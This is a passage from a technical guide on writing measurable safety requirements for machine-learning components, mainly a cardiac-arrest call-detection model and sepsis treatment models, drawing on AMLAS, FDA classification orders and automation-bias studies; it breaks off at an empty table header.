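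If handlers continue to ignore 30% of the important alerts, the model can miss at most 5.4% of arrests if the total is to stay within 10%. If a better interface cuts the ignored alerts to 20%, the model can miss up to 9.6%. The second combination looks more achievable, so the service could allocate the requirement as follows.

| Part | Allocated requirement (invented numbers) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
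| Trained model | Flags at least 91% of arrests | Recorded calls kept out of training |
| Interface and handlers together | Handlers act on at least 80% of correct alerts in calls that handlers working alone missed | Simulated calls with the real screen |
| Procedure and training | When the model misses an arrest, handlers recognise it at least nine-tenths as often as handlers without the model | Simulated calls, some with the model and some without |
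| Model and handlers compared | Handlers working alone miss at most 60% of the arrests the model misses | Past calls replayed through the model |
| Fixed rule | The screen shows a fault within 5 seconds if the model stops | Software test |

With these figures, handlers would miss about 97 of every 1,000 arrests. The margin is only three arrests per 1,000, and it depends on handlers' own skills staying as they are. If they missed 30% of arrests unaided instead of 25%, the total would rise to about 107 per 1,000.

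The requirements also affect one another. If the developer lowers the alert threshold to flag more arrests, the extra false alarms may lead handlers to ignore more alerts. A better model is likely to improve on the easier calls first, so the arrests it still misses may be ones that handlers miss more than 60% of the time. The service therefore has to measure the overlap again for each new model.

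### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

The 80% and nine-tenths figures in this allocation are claims about human behaviour. Experiments on automation bias give reason to test such claims before relying on them.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the very experienced only 45.5%.

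More recent trials use language models, which give advice in fluent sentences. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions.

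The planted errors affected three of the six cases, according to the newsletter AI-Rx, and average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group that saw them against 84.9% in the other. The gap was wider for physicians' top-choice diagnoses, where accuracy was 18.3 percentage points lower. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because half the cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the first group's average diagnostic accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

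These physicians had training, could choose not to use the AI and were free to reject its advice. A hospital might list those three conditions as its controls against automation bias, but the trial suggests that they are not enough. The comparison group received good AI advice, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done without AI. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the first group missing the benefit of good advice, rather than from harm caused by the errors. A trial with a third, unaided group could separate the two effects.

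Researchers have also started to test remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked with ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some of the physicians received prompts meant to help them match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial concern people trusting a model too much. They are relevant to the smaller number in the calculation, the tenth of calls in which a missing alert reassures the handler. If that share were a quarter, the original system would miss 15.3% of arrests instead of 14.4%, and would fail even the looser target of recognising 85%. The studies provide little evidence about handlers ignoring alerts, which is a matter of trusting the model too little. Planting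 errors in a third or half of the cases also makes them far more frequent than in normal practice. People may check a model less when it is seldom wrong, so a laboratory result could be too favourable.

#### A case where the combination did better

Clinicians can also gain a lot from a model. One example is NaviCam ProScan, which analyses video from a camera capsule that the patient swallows and marks images that may show lesions in the small bowel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the software before allowing its sale. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan* describes a study of 133 patients and 22 readers in seven European countries. A reader at the patient's own centre first viewed the video without AI, and a reader at another centre then viewed it with the software's marks.

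An expert board found significant lesions in 105 patients. The unaided readers missed 22 of them and the AI-assisted readers missed seven. Average reading time fell from almost 34 minutes to less than four.

Neither group reported a lesion in a patient who had none, although the software produces many false alarms. In a separate test without clinicians, it flagged 56 of the 89 patients whom experts had judged normal. The assisted readers seem to have been good at dismissing false marks, which only requires looking at the marked image. They had more trouble avoiding misses. They missed seven patients, all of whom an unaided reader must have caught, because the assisted readers found every patient the unaided readers had missed. The study did not record what the software alone had marked, so it is unclear whether the software also missed these seven patients or the readers dismissed correct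 marks.

The study also gives evidence of what "the clinician will check" means in practice. Under the product's stated limitations, clinicians should always review the entire video carefully. A reader who finishes in four minutes is unlikely to have examined the whole video as closely as an unaided reader who takes 34. The time saved, the product's main benefit, probably comes from skipping part of the check that its safety relies on. The results were still good in this study, but every reader had interpreted more than 500 of these videos, and the FDA notes that over-reliance may matter more among less experienced clinicians.

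### How the FDA matches risks with evidence

When the FDA places a new type of device in class II, its middle category of risk, it can attach special controls, conditions that every device of that type must meet. The classification order lists the risks to health and pairs each with the measures that address it, so it publicly records how the safety requirements were divided among those measures. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two such orders from 30 November, one for software that analyses capsule videos and one for software that predicts the effects of destroying tissue. Both formalise decisions the FDA made in December 2023.

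FDA (2024) set out the controls for capsule software in a letter to the maker of ProScan. It separates two sources of error that lead to the same harm. One is failure of the algorithm, which may mark healthy tissue, overlook a lesion, or misjudge which part of the digestive tract an image shows and so leave it unanalysed. The other is a clinician who relies on the software too much. Against algorithm failure, the FDA lists:

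- testing of the algorithm on its own, without any interaction with a clinician
- clinical performance testing
- software verification, validation and hazard analysis
- electrical, thermal and mechanical safety tests, for devices that include hardware
- surveillance after the product goes on sale
- labelling

It lists only clinical performance testing, surveillance and labelling as measures against over-reliance. This second list rightly omits testing the algorithm alone, since no test without a clinician can detect over-reliance. A team can check its own requirements in the same way by asking, for each hazard, whether the planned test could reveal it.

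The controls also require the test data to come from different sites than the training data and to represent the intended patients, and the manufacturer must report results for relevant subgroups. The label must warn clinicians to review the software's findings "or the lack thereof", which covers cases where a clinician is reassured because the software found nothing.

The FDA also required a study after launch that measures performance before and after the physician's input and compares assisted readings with unaided ones. The study supporting the approval could not separate the software's contribution from the physician's. A service that knows only the combined result cannot work out what would happen with a weaker model or less experienced staff. The missed-arrest calculation has the same problem if someone measures only the total.

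#### The controls on users vary between devices

In other recent orders, the FDA gives more weight to usability. The table shows the control measures it pairs with risks that arise from users.

| Software | Risk that involves the user | Paired measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule video analysis | Over-reliance leads to a false or missed finding | Clinical performance testing, surveillance after sale, labelling |
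| Heart-condition alerts | Over-reliance on the output when deciding on follow-up | Human factors assessment, labelling |
| Pain measurement under anaesthesia | Misinterpretation or over-reliance leads to delayed or wrong treatment | Usability assessment, labelling |
| Anatomy labels on live ultrasound | Someone without the expertise uses the device | Labelling |
| Imaging software with planned updates | Users misunderstand a change and misuse the software | Documentation and risk assessment of the changes, labelling |

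The rows on pain measurement and ultrasound come from two orders FDA (2026) issued on 1 June. The ultrasound order also requires testing whether users can identify anatomy correctly after reading only the instructions, but pairs this test with a different risk, the inaccurate location of a structure. The last row comes from FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), which treats an update as a hazard even when the new version works as planned, because users may expect it to behave like the old one.

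The second order of 30 November requires no usability test. It covers software that predicts how much liver tissue a heat treatment has destroyed, as a scan would show it a day later. Innolitics' *BioTraceIO Lite* reproduces the FDA's decision. The special controls are clinical performance testing, software verification and validation, and labelling that includes a description of the user's workflow. In the main study, the predicted area overlapped with the next-day scan by 85.5% on average, compared with 76.8% for a scan taken right after treatment. These results are evidence about the software's map, but physicians are responsible for following the instruction not to rely on the map alone when managing patients, and none of the special controls requires a test of whether they do.

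#### The order closest to the emergency call

The heart-alert software resembles the emergency-call example most closely, because both raise an alert for a rare condition and leave the decision to a person. According to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026), the order took effect on 11 September 2026. It began with Viz HCM, which looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, in routine electrocardiograms.

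FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* reports that the software flagged 68.4% of patients with the condition and 0.9% of those without it. If two people in a thousand have the condition, only about one alert in seven is correct. The software misses almost a third of patients with the condition, so users who treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear would do harm. The FDA requires a label warning against this and a human factors assessment of whether users might misinterpret the output.

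The manufacturer's usability test had 16 clinical users work through two scenarios. None made a use error, all said they would not rely on the device to make a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the alert. The result is encouraging but proves little about how often users would respond in practice, because the 95% confidence interval for the acknowledgement rate runs from about 70% to almost 100%. If a cardiac arrest alert had the same result, handlers might ignore three alerts in ten or almost none, and the missed-arrest calculation gives very different totals for the two rates. What users say they would do is also weaker evidence than what they do when the software is wrong. A test of over-reliance needs cases in which the condition is present and no alert appears.

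None of these orders sets a minimum detection rate or a minimum share of alerts that users must heed. The heart-alert order lets the manufacturer choose its performance goals but requires it to justify them in light of the risks of follow-up testing. A team can therefore use the FDA's pairings to choose the kind of evidence for each risk, but it has to get the numbers from a calculation like the one for missed arrests.

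Labelling appears in every row of the table, but it is the weakest measure there because it relies on the user to control the risk. Under DCB0160, an English ambulance service would itself have to put a supplier's warning about blank screens into practice. The service could test the result by simulating calls in which the model misses the arrest and counting how many handlers still start CPR instructions.

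## Writing measurable requirements for the model

Once a team has decided how much the model must contribute, someone has to turn that into conditions a developer can test. Stage 1 of AMLAS ends with a short list of safety requirements on the ML component, which do not yet include metrics. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for an argument that links these requirements to the hazards.

Stage 2 is to turn this list into model requirements and check that they still serve their purpose. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that barely meets them. The earlier calculation of missed arrests was a crude simulation of this kind.

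The model requirements must cover both performance and robustness for the outputs that the hazard analysis found to matter. Errors of the same type can have very different effects. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. They also note that some requirements can't be tested on the model alone. For example, how quickly an alert appears also depends on the hardware.

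Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through both stages for a car that must recognise stop signs. Stage 1 gives three requirements on the object detector:

- It detects a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
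- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In stage 2, they replace all three with one model requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. A detector could therefore reach 0.90 by locating signs very accurately while missing more than 5% of them. The score also averages over many detection thresholds, whereas the car will use only one. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to show that a model with this score will meet the original requirements, but keeping three separate measures would be simpler. The 2021 guidance also warns against relying on a single measure.

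### What manufacturers told the NHS

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers through three one-hour workshops with each. One manufacturer makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that its staff can coach them beforehand.

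The mammography company measured sensitivity, specificity, the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for more tests, and it checked them at each new site. The other company required an area under the curve above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death. Both companies reasoned that a model with better metrics must be safer, because a false negative could harm a patient. They did not derive their targets from system-level safety requirements.

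The second company's targets show why this reasoning is not enough. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who will need unplanned care than to a random patient who won't. It measures how well the model ranks patients, but it doesn't show how many the model will miss at the threshold in use. A target of no false negatives relates more directly to the harm, but a model could meet it by flagging everyone, and no finite test can prove that the true false-negative rate is zero.

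The review covered only two companies, so it can't establish how common this practice is. It does show that competent manufacturers can have plenty of metrics whose values have no documented reason.

#### Two objections to AMLAS

These companies would not have found the missing numbers in AMLAS. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that it provides "only high-level guidance" and does not prescribe how to write a requirement. The objection is fair, because the 2021 guidance includes an example requirement that a component identify people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but does not explain where 0.93 comes from. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

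The other objection is that AMLAS covers too little of how people interact with the model. Laher and colleagues wanted it to specify where clinicians should take part, and noted that it gives no explicit role to the organisation deploying the model. The reply is that AMLAS takes system-level requirements as its input, and these should already cover human factors. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which followed the review, lists automation bias, situational awareness and teamwork between people and machines among the things to consider at that point.

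This reply is right about the division of work, but it only helps teams that do the earlier work properly, which is hard. Paterson and colleagues report that researchers who applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, the sepsis system, found defining the scope and the model requirements a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatments together before they could work out how the model might contribute to them.

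### A sentence pattern for requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a more concrete pattern for writing the requirement itself. They start from a conventional requirement that a lane detector output the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible. Taken literally, the requirement is broken by a single missed marking, and it sets no limit on how far off the positions may be. Their pattern has eight elements that a writer must fill in. The last column of the table, read from top to bottom, gives a complete requirement for the cardiac arrest model, with invented numbers.

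| Element | What it settles | Cardiac arrest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The operating conditions covered | In emergency calls in English, |
| Condition | When the requirement applies | when the patient is in cardiac arrest, |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | the classifier's score |
| Relation | How it must compare with the criterion | shall exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit | the alert threshold |
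| Number of inputs | How many outputs count | in at least one update before the call ends, |
| Probability of failure | How often the model may fail | with a probability of failure of at most 9% per call, |
| Confidence | How certain the result must be | shown with 95% confidence. |

The 9% comes from the allocation in the previous section, which required the model to flag at least 91% of arrests. The confidence element makes the test stricter. To pass on 1,000 recorded arrests, a model could miss only about 74, rather than 90, because a model with a true miss rate slightly above 9% might miss only 90 by luck. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the exact meaning of the confidence element to later work, so a team that borrows the pattern should define it.

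Filling in the number of inputs shows that the requirement lacks a time limit. The Copenhagen model updated its score every second, so it had about 400 chances to pass the threshold in a seven-minute call. An alert in the last minute would satisfy the requirement but come too late to help. The team therefore needs a second requirement with the same pattern, for example that the score passes the threshold within 90 seconds in at least 80% of arrests.

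The condition also needs to account for patients who are still conscious when the call begins. If a patient's heart stops in the fourth minute, no model can detect the arrest within 90 seconds of the start of the call. Reviewers would have to mark when the arrest began in each recording, or when the caller first described a sign of it, and measure the 90 seconds from that point.

### Deriving the number

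Whoever writes a requirement still has to work out the numbers that the pattern leaves blank. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive these numbers for a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on an American highway. For the whole system, the probability that the car leaves the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The error in the software's estimate of the car's position may therefore exceed 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive video frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

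The next step is to find how often the model may be wrong in a single frame. Errors tend to cluster, since a worn marking stays in view for many frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame, and they require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They calculate that the error rate must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. However, they adopt a requirement of 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They say they weighed the calculation against other safeguards and validation results, but they give no figures for either. The adopted number is therefore a judgement that a reader can't trace to the system-level target.

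The calculation has its own problem. The limit of 0.027 follows from multiplying 143 error probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before. If *p* is the error rate in the first frame, the condition is:

*p*¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With *p* at 0.027, the calculated probability of an error passes 1 after about 75 frames and exceeds 27 by the last, but a probability can't exceed 1. If each probability is capped at 1, the same condition allows an error rate of about 0.24, so an accuracy of 0.889 would pass easily. If errors grow by 10% per frame instead of 5%, the limit falls to about 0.14. The limit depends heavily on how errors cluster, and the 5% was assumed, not measured.

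The position requirement has a different flaw. It limits the mean squared error to less than "0.66 m", but the hazard comes from large errors that last, and an average can stay low even when some errors are dangerous. The unit is also wrong, because squared error is measured in square metres. A model that places both lane markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame has a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres, so it passes even though its error always exceeds 0.66 metres. Limiting the longest run of frames in which the error exceeds 0.66 metres would match the hazard more closely.

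#### The same problem with simpler mathematics

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error rate in a way that is easier to check. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system must fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six.

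If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and misses are independent from one image to the next, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 1 in 20,000. The system would barely meet its target at a miss rate of 12.4%, so Pai requires at most 10% to leave a margin.

The result depends on Pai's stated assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. But twelve images taken a moment apart show the same sign in the same fog. In the worst case, a model with a 10% miss rate would miss all 12 images of one sign in ten and no images of the other signs. The system would then fail 500 times as often as its target allows, even though the model had met its requirement.

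Like the images, the scores in an emergency call are not independent, because they all come from one caller describing one patient. A team should therefore set the detection rate per call, as in the sentence above, and not per update.

### Choosing the operating point

A requirement on detection must also be paired with one that limits false alerts. In an invented example, a service receives 500,000 emergency calls a year, of which 2,000 concern a cardiac arrest. The model detects 85% of the arrests (its sensitivity) and raises no alert in 98% of the other calls (its specificity).

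The model then raises 1,700 true alerts and 9,960 false ones, which is 2% of the other 498,000 calls. Only 15% of its alerts are true, and the control room gets about 27 false alerts and fewer than five true ones a day.

If the service wants at least one alert in three to be real, it can accept at most two false alerts for each true one, or 3,400 a year. That is 0.68% of the other calls, so the specificity has to be about 99.3%. Raising the specificity from 98% to 99.3% removes two-thirds of the false alerts.

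Dispatchers' performance gives some idea of whether one in three is reasonable. In Copenhagen, 55.8% of the arrests that dispatchers suspected were real, according to Blomberg and colleagues. A systematic review, *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, found that a median of 67.4% were real and that dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of arrests. Another review, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, cites a study in which only 26.8% of suspected arrests were real. A model that is right one time in three would therefore raise more false alarms than most dispatchers do, but it might catch arrests that they miss.

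The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common cardiac arrests are. If only 1,000 of the 500,000 calls concerned an arrest, one in five alerts would be correct with the same model and threshold. A developer can't control how common arrests are, so the model requirement should specify sensitivity and specificity. The service should record the assumed number of arrests alongside that requirement and check the number against its own calls.

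Raising the alert threshold until the specificity reaches 99.3% will lower the sensitivity, perhaps well below 85%. If no threshold meets both requirements, the developer must improve the model or the service must change the allocation.

If dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra urgent responses for each additional arrest recognised. Someone with authority over the service has to decide whether that is acceptable, taking into account the other patients who would wait longer for an ambulance.

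Sujan and colleagues suggest that too many false alerts may also have weakened the model's effect in that trial by making dispatchers lose confidence in it. They also suggest that dispatchers may already have recognised so many arrests that there was little room for improvement. The trial did not investigate the reasons, so a service can't assume that fewer false alerts would have produced a better result.

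Published research is little help in setting the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them developed a model, but none of the eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the calls it gives a 30% probability of cardiac arrest turn out to be cardiac arrests. Without that check, a service can't assume that a 30% threshold corresponds to a 30% chance of arrest, so it has to choose its threshold by counting true and false alerts on its own recordings.

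### Requirements based on physiology

A model can meet limits on its error rates and still behave absurdly in particular cases. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this problem for an artificial pancreas, which measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts the insulin dose. Their model uses the past hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. As well as limiting its average error, they wrote requirements based on how the body works:

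- Glucose does not rise or fall faster than physiology allows.
- A meal raises glucose after a certain time.
- Insulin lowers glucose, also after a delay.
- Exercise lowers glucose.

The model's average error, measured as root mean squared error, was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. The team then used formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a property holds for every input in a given range, not just a sample. The model violated every physiological property they checked over the full ranges found in the data. They could not check the effect of exercise because their data did not include it.

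The data help explain how a model could do so well on one test and so badly on the other. They came from simulated patients, and 99.75% of the samples were in the normal glucose range. The average error therefore almost entirely reflected situations where a wrong prediction is least likely to matter.

Bagheri and colleagues then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the properties held. One property required the model to predict that glucose would exceed 200 mg/dL after a particular meal. The property held when every reading in the past hour was exactly 180, but not when the readings could vary between 180 and 183. A larger network passed both versions but violated a property about insulin that the smaller one had satisfied. Adjusting thresholds this way is useful for learning about a model, but a threshold adjusted until the model passes is not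 an acceptance criterion. Bagheri and colleagues say that physicians need to help choose the values.

The requirements also lost some of their medical meaning when the team turned them into formulas. One requirement concerns the delay between injecting insulin and the disposal of glucose, and another concerns when blood insulin peaks. Both became the same formula about glucose because the model does not predict insulin levels.

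For a cardiac arrest model, a requirement of this type could be that adding "he's not breathing" to a transcript never lowers the score. But "he's not breathing as fast as before" contains the same words and may describe a patient who is recovering. Fewer fixed rules apply to spoken language than to glucose, so clinicians would have to write such requirements for whole statements and look for exceptions.

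### Patients and conditions that an overall figure hides

Most of the remaining requirements repeat the detection requirement for a narrower context or specify what should happen when the model can't perform its task. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Purpose | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Patient or caller subgroup | The model flags at least 85% of arrests in calls made in Welsh. |
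| Rare presentation | It flags at least 80% of arrests in which the caller first describes a seizure. |
| Noisy input | Traffic noise at a specified level lowers the share of arrests flagged by at most 5 percentage points. |
| Missing input | If the component cannot transcribe 10 seconds of speech in any 30, the screen shows a fault. |
| Abstention | The model abstains in at most 2% of calls, and any arrest among them counts as missed. |
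| Data drift | The component sends a warning if the monthly number of alerts leaves the range of 8 to 12 per 1,000 calls. |

#### Subgroups and rare conditions

A subgroup requirement should set a minimum level of performance for each group. A limit on the difference between groups is not enough, because a developer could meet it by making the model worse for the larger group. The hazard analysis should guide the choice of groups, which may be defined by the caller's situation rather than the patient's. In the Copenhagen trial, about 4% of callers could not get to the patient. Such callers can report less, so a model that depends on descriptions of breathing may do badly on their calls.

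The same problem is worse for rare conditions. The NHS guidance warns that a high overall score is unlikely to hold for conditions with too little data. The team should name the rare presentations that clinicians worry about and give each its own requirement. If there are too few recordings to test one, the team can collect more or have actors simulate calls, although simulated calls are weaker evidence. It can also declare that the model does not cover that presentation. Those patients' safety then depends entirely on the handlers, so the service has to revisit the allocation and tell the handlers.

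#### Noise and other variation

For robustness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs can vary, such as differences between patients, outside conditions and known weaknesses of the equipment. Paterson and colleagues do this for stop signs, listing six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels for each. The model must achieve the same score of 0.90 across all of them. Even this short list gives 1,728 combinations, some of which will be too rare to test properly.

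Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operating conditions into smaller sets and attach performance requirements to each. They begin with one simple set, such as driving in sunshine, and add more until the sets together cover everything that affects the model. Experts leave out features that make no difference, such as air temperature for a lane detector, and record the omission. For emergency calls, the starting set might be a calm English speaker next to the patient on a clear line. The team would then add noise, regional accents, distress and callers who are not in the same room as the patient.

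This approach lets a team set different limits for different conditions, which is more realistic than demanding the same performance everywhere. It also makes it easier for a weak model to pass because the limits are lenient. For each lenient limit, the team should therefore explain who or what protects the affected patients instead.

#### Missing input and abstention

In the NHS review, one manufacturer's mammography software did not process images it could not read, while the other manufacturer filled gaps in patient records from alternative sources. Filling gaps keeps the model running, but a wrong value may lead to a confident wrong prediction. Declining to give an output, known as abstention, is safer if somebody notices and takes over.

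Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 850 of 1,000 arrests. The developer then lets it abstain on difficult calls, and it abstains on 100 of the arrests, 80 of which it would have missed. Of the remaining 900, it flags 830, or 92%. The model now appears to meet the 91% requirement, although it finds 20 fewer arrests. The sample requirement therefore counts arrests on which the model abstains as missed, and limits how often it may abstain.

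#### Data drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs after developers have trained the model, for example when a new telephone system alters the sound of calls. The NHS guidance asks manufacturers to set a specific requirement for it. When the model receives data unlike its training data, it should either still make a prediction or flag a safety warning.

A drift requirement needs a measure that the software can calculate without knowing which patients were in arrest, because that information may arrive weeks later. The number of alerts is one candidate. If the model detects 85% of arrests and one in three alerts is real, the invented service would expect about 10 alerts per 1,000 calls. A rise to 15 might mean that the model has begun to flag more ordinary calls as arrests. However, the number of alerts can fail to reveal drift, because extra false alerts could offset missed arrests and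 leave the total unchanged.

### Requirements on the training data

Because a model learns its behaviour from examples, AMLAS also calls for requirements on the data. Hawkins and colleagues group them under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Data are relevant if they resemble what the model will receive in use. The images for an X-ray model meant for British hospitals should come from the types of machine used there. A cardiac arrest model for Wales needs recordings made through the telephone system it will be used with, with British accents and the service's own script of questions.

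Completeness means that the data cover the full range of conditions in the robustness requirements. Each of those conditions should lead to a data requirement, such as a minimum number of arrest calls with heavy background noise. The data in the artificial pancreas study would be incomplete for a device meant for all adults with type 1 diabetes, because the simulated patients included no elderly people and nobody heavier than 118 kg.

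Balance concerns how many examples there are of each type. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury whose training data came from patients who were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use it for women too. When an event is rare, developers often train the model on a much higher proportion of positive cases than occurs in practice, but they should not use data with that mix to estimate how many alerts will be false. If a test set had equal numbers of arrests and other calls, 98% of alerts from a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% would be correct, compared with 15% in the invented service.

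Accuracy covers the measurements and the labels. Blomberg and colleagues confirmed arrests against a national registry instead of relying on dispatchers' records. If developers used the dispatchers' own judgements as training labels, the model would learn to miss arrests similar to those the dispatchers missed. Many clinical labels can't be checked against a registry and depend on expert opinion. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for eye images whose errors fell by 30% when researchers replaced the majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same specialists had agreed on through discussion.

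## Specifying acceptable behaviour when clinicians disagree about the right answer

Testers can use a national registry to check whether a patient was in cardiac arrest, and so count the arrests a model missed, but no registry can tell them how a doctor should have treated a patient with sepsis. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

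A large trial did not end the disagreement. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to restricted fluids and early vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. Over the next 24 hours, the restricted group received a median of 1.1 litres and the other group 2.2 litres. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, although fluid on the lungs was more common in the group that received more (5.0% against 0.6%). Some patients may still do better with one approach, but a tester cannot mark a model's recommendation as an error just because it is a litre more than the doctor gave.

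The choice of drug is also less settled than before. According to Guideline Central (2026), the latest international guidelines only "suggest" norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, whereas the previous edition "recommended" it.

A developer can still write a partial specification, which rules out some outputs without defining the best one. Two British studies tried this with models trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Both used reinforcement learning, in which the developer awards points for good results, such as survival, and the algorithm uses the records to find the treatments that should earn the most points.

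### From one hazard to six requirements

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from a published model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They first mapped the care pathway around it, in which a doctor decides on doses, sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, and a nurse then gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their advice before the doctor decides, but Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that later studies could measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions.

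Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then applied SHARD to the pathway. They found six hazards in delivering vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay. They did not use the guide word "early", because researchers still dispute whether earlier vasopressors help. Nobody can say what "too early" means without some idea of the right time, so clinical disagreement can keep a hazard off the list before anyone writes a requirement.

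The study examines one hazard in detail, a sudden change between two consecutive vasopressor doses. The concentration of the vasopressor norepinephrine in the body halves within seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. This hazard suits a partial specification because doctors who disagree about the right dose can still agree that it should not change suddenly.

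The team found 19 possible causes.

| Where the cause arises | Causes | What controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug (1–6) | A kinked line, a pump failure, a disconnected line, a syringe without the drug, an error in preparing the dose, poor adjustment by the nurse | Mostly existing safeguards, such as pump alarms |
| The doctor's final decision (7–9) | Failure to check the current dose, a sharp change in the doctor's own first plan, acceptance of a sharp change from the model | Training, and explanations of the model |
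| The model (10–14) | Inadequate inputs, a coarse reward, an unsuitable cost function, poorly tuned settings, unsuitable training data | Requirements R1 to R5 |
| The data entering the model (15–19) | Corrupted data, another patient's details, wrong values or units, another patient's test results, incorrect test results | Left to interface design |

The top requirement on the model, R0, reads: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice." Five more support it, one for each cause within the model:

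- R1: the inputs are sufficient to control sudden changes.
- R2: an appropriate reward reflects the clinical outcome that doctors want.
- R3: an appropriate cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, penalises hazardous behaviour.
- R4: developers tune the model's settings on a separate validation data set.
- R5: developers select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis.

An auditor could check R4 and R5, but they concern how developers build the model, not what it outputs. R1 to R3 depend on the words "sufficient" and "appropriate", which no test can measure. Only R0 concerns what the model recommends, and it is not quantified.

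### Testing the sudden changes

The first version of the model used 47 facts about the patient, updated every four hours, to choose among 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. It earned 15 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards for changes in organ failure and in blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Jia and colleagues matched these design choices to requirements R1 to R5 and considered each one satisfied.

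They then tested the model on the records of 2,160 patients and found each patient's largest change between consecutive doses. They counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). The table also gives the estimated reward that Jia (2021) reports in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* for the same three sets of decisions.

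| Who or what chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change | Share of patients | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
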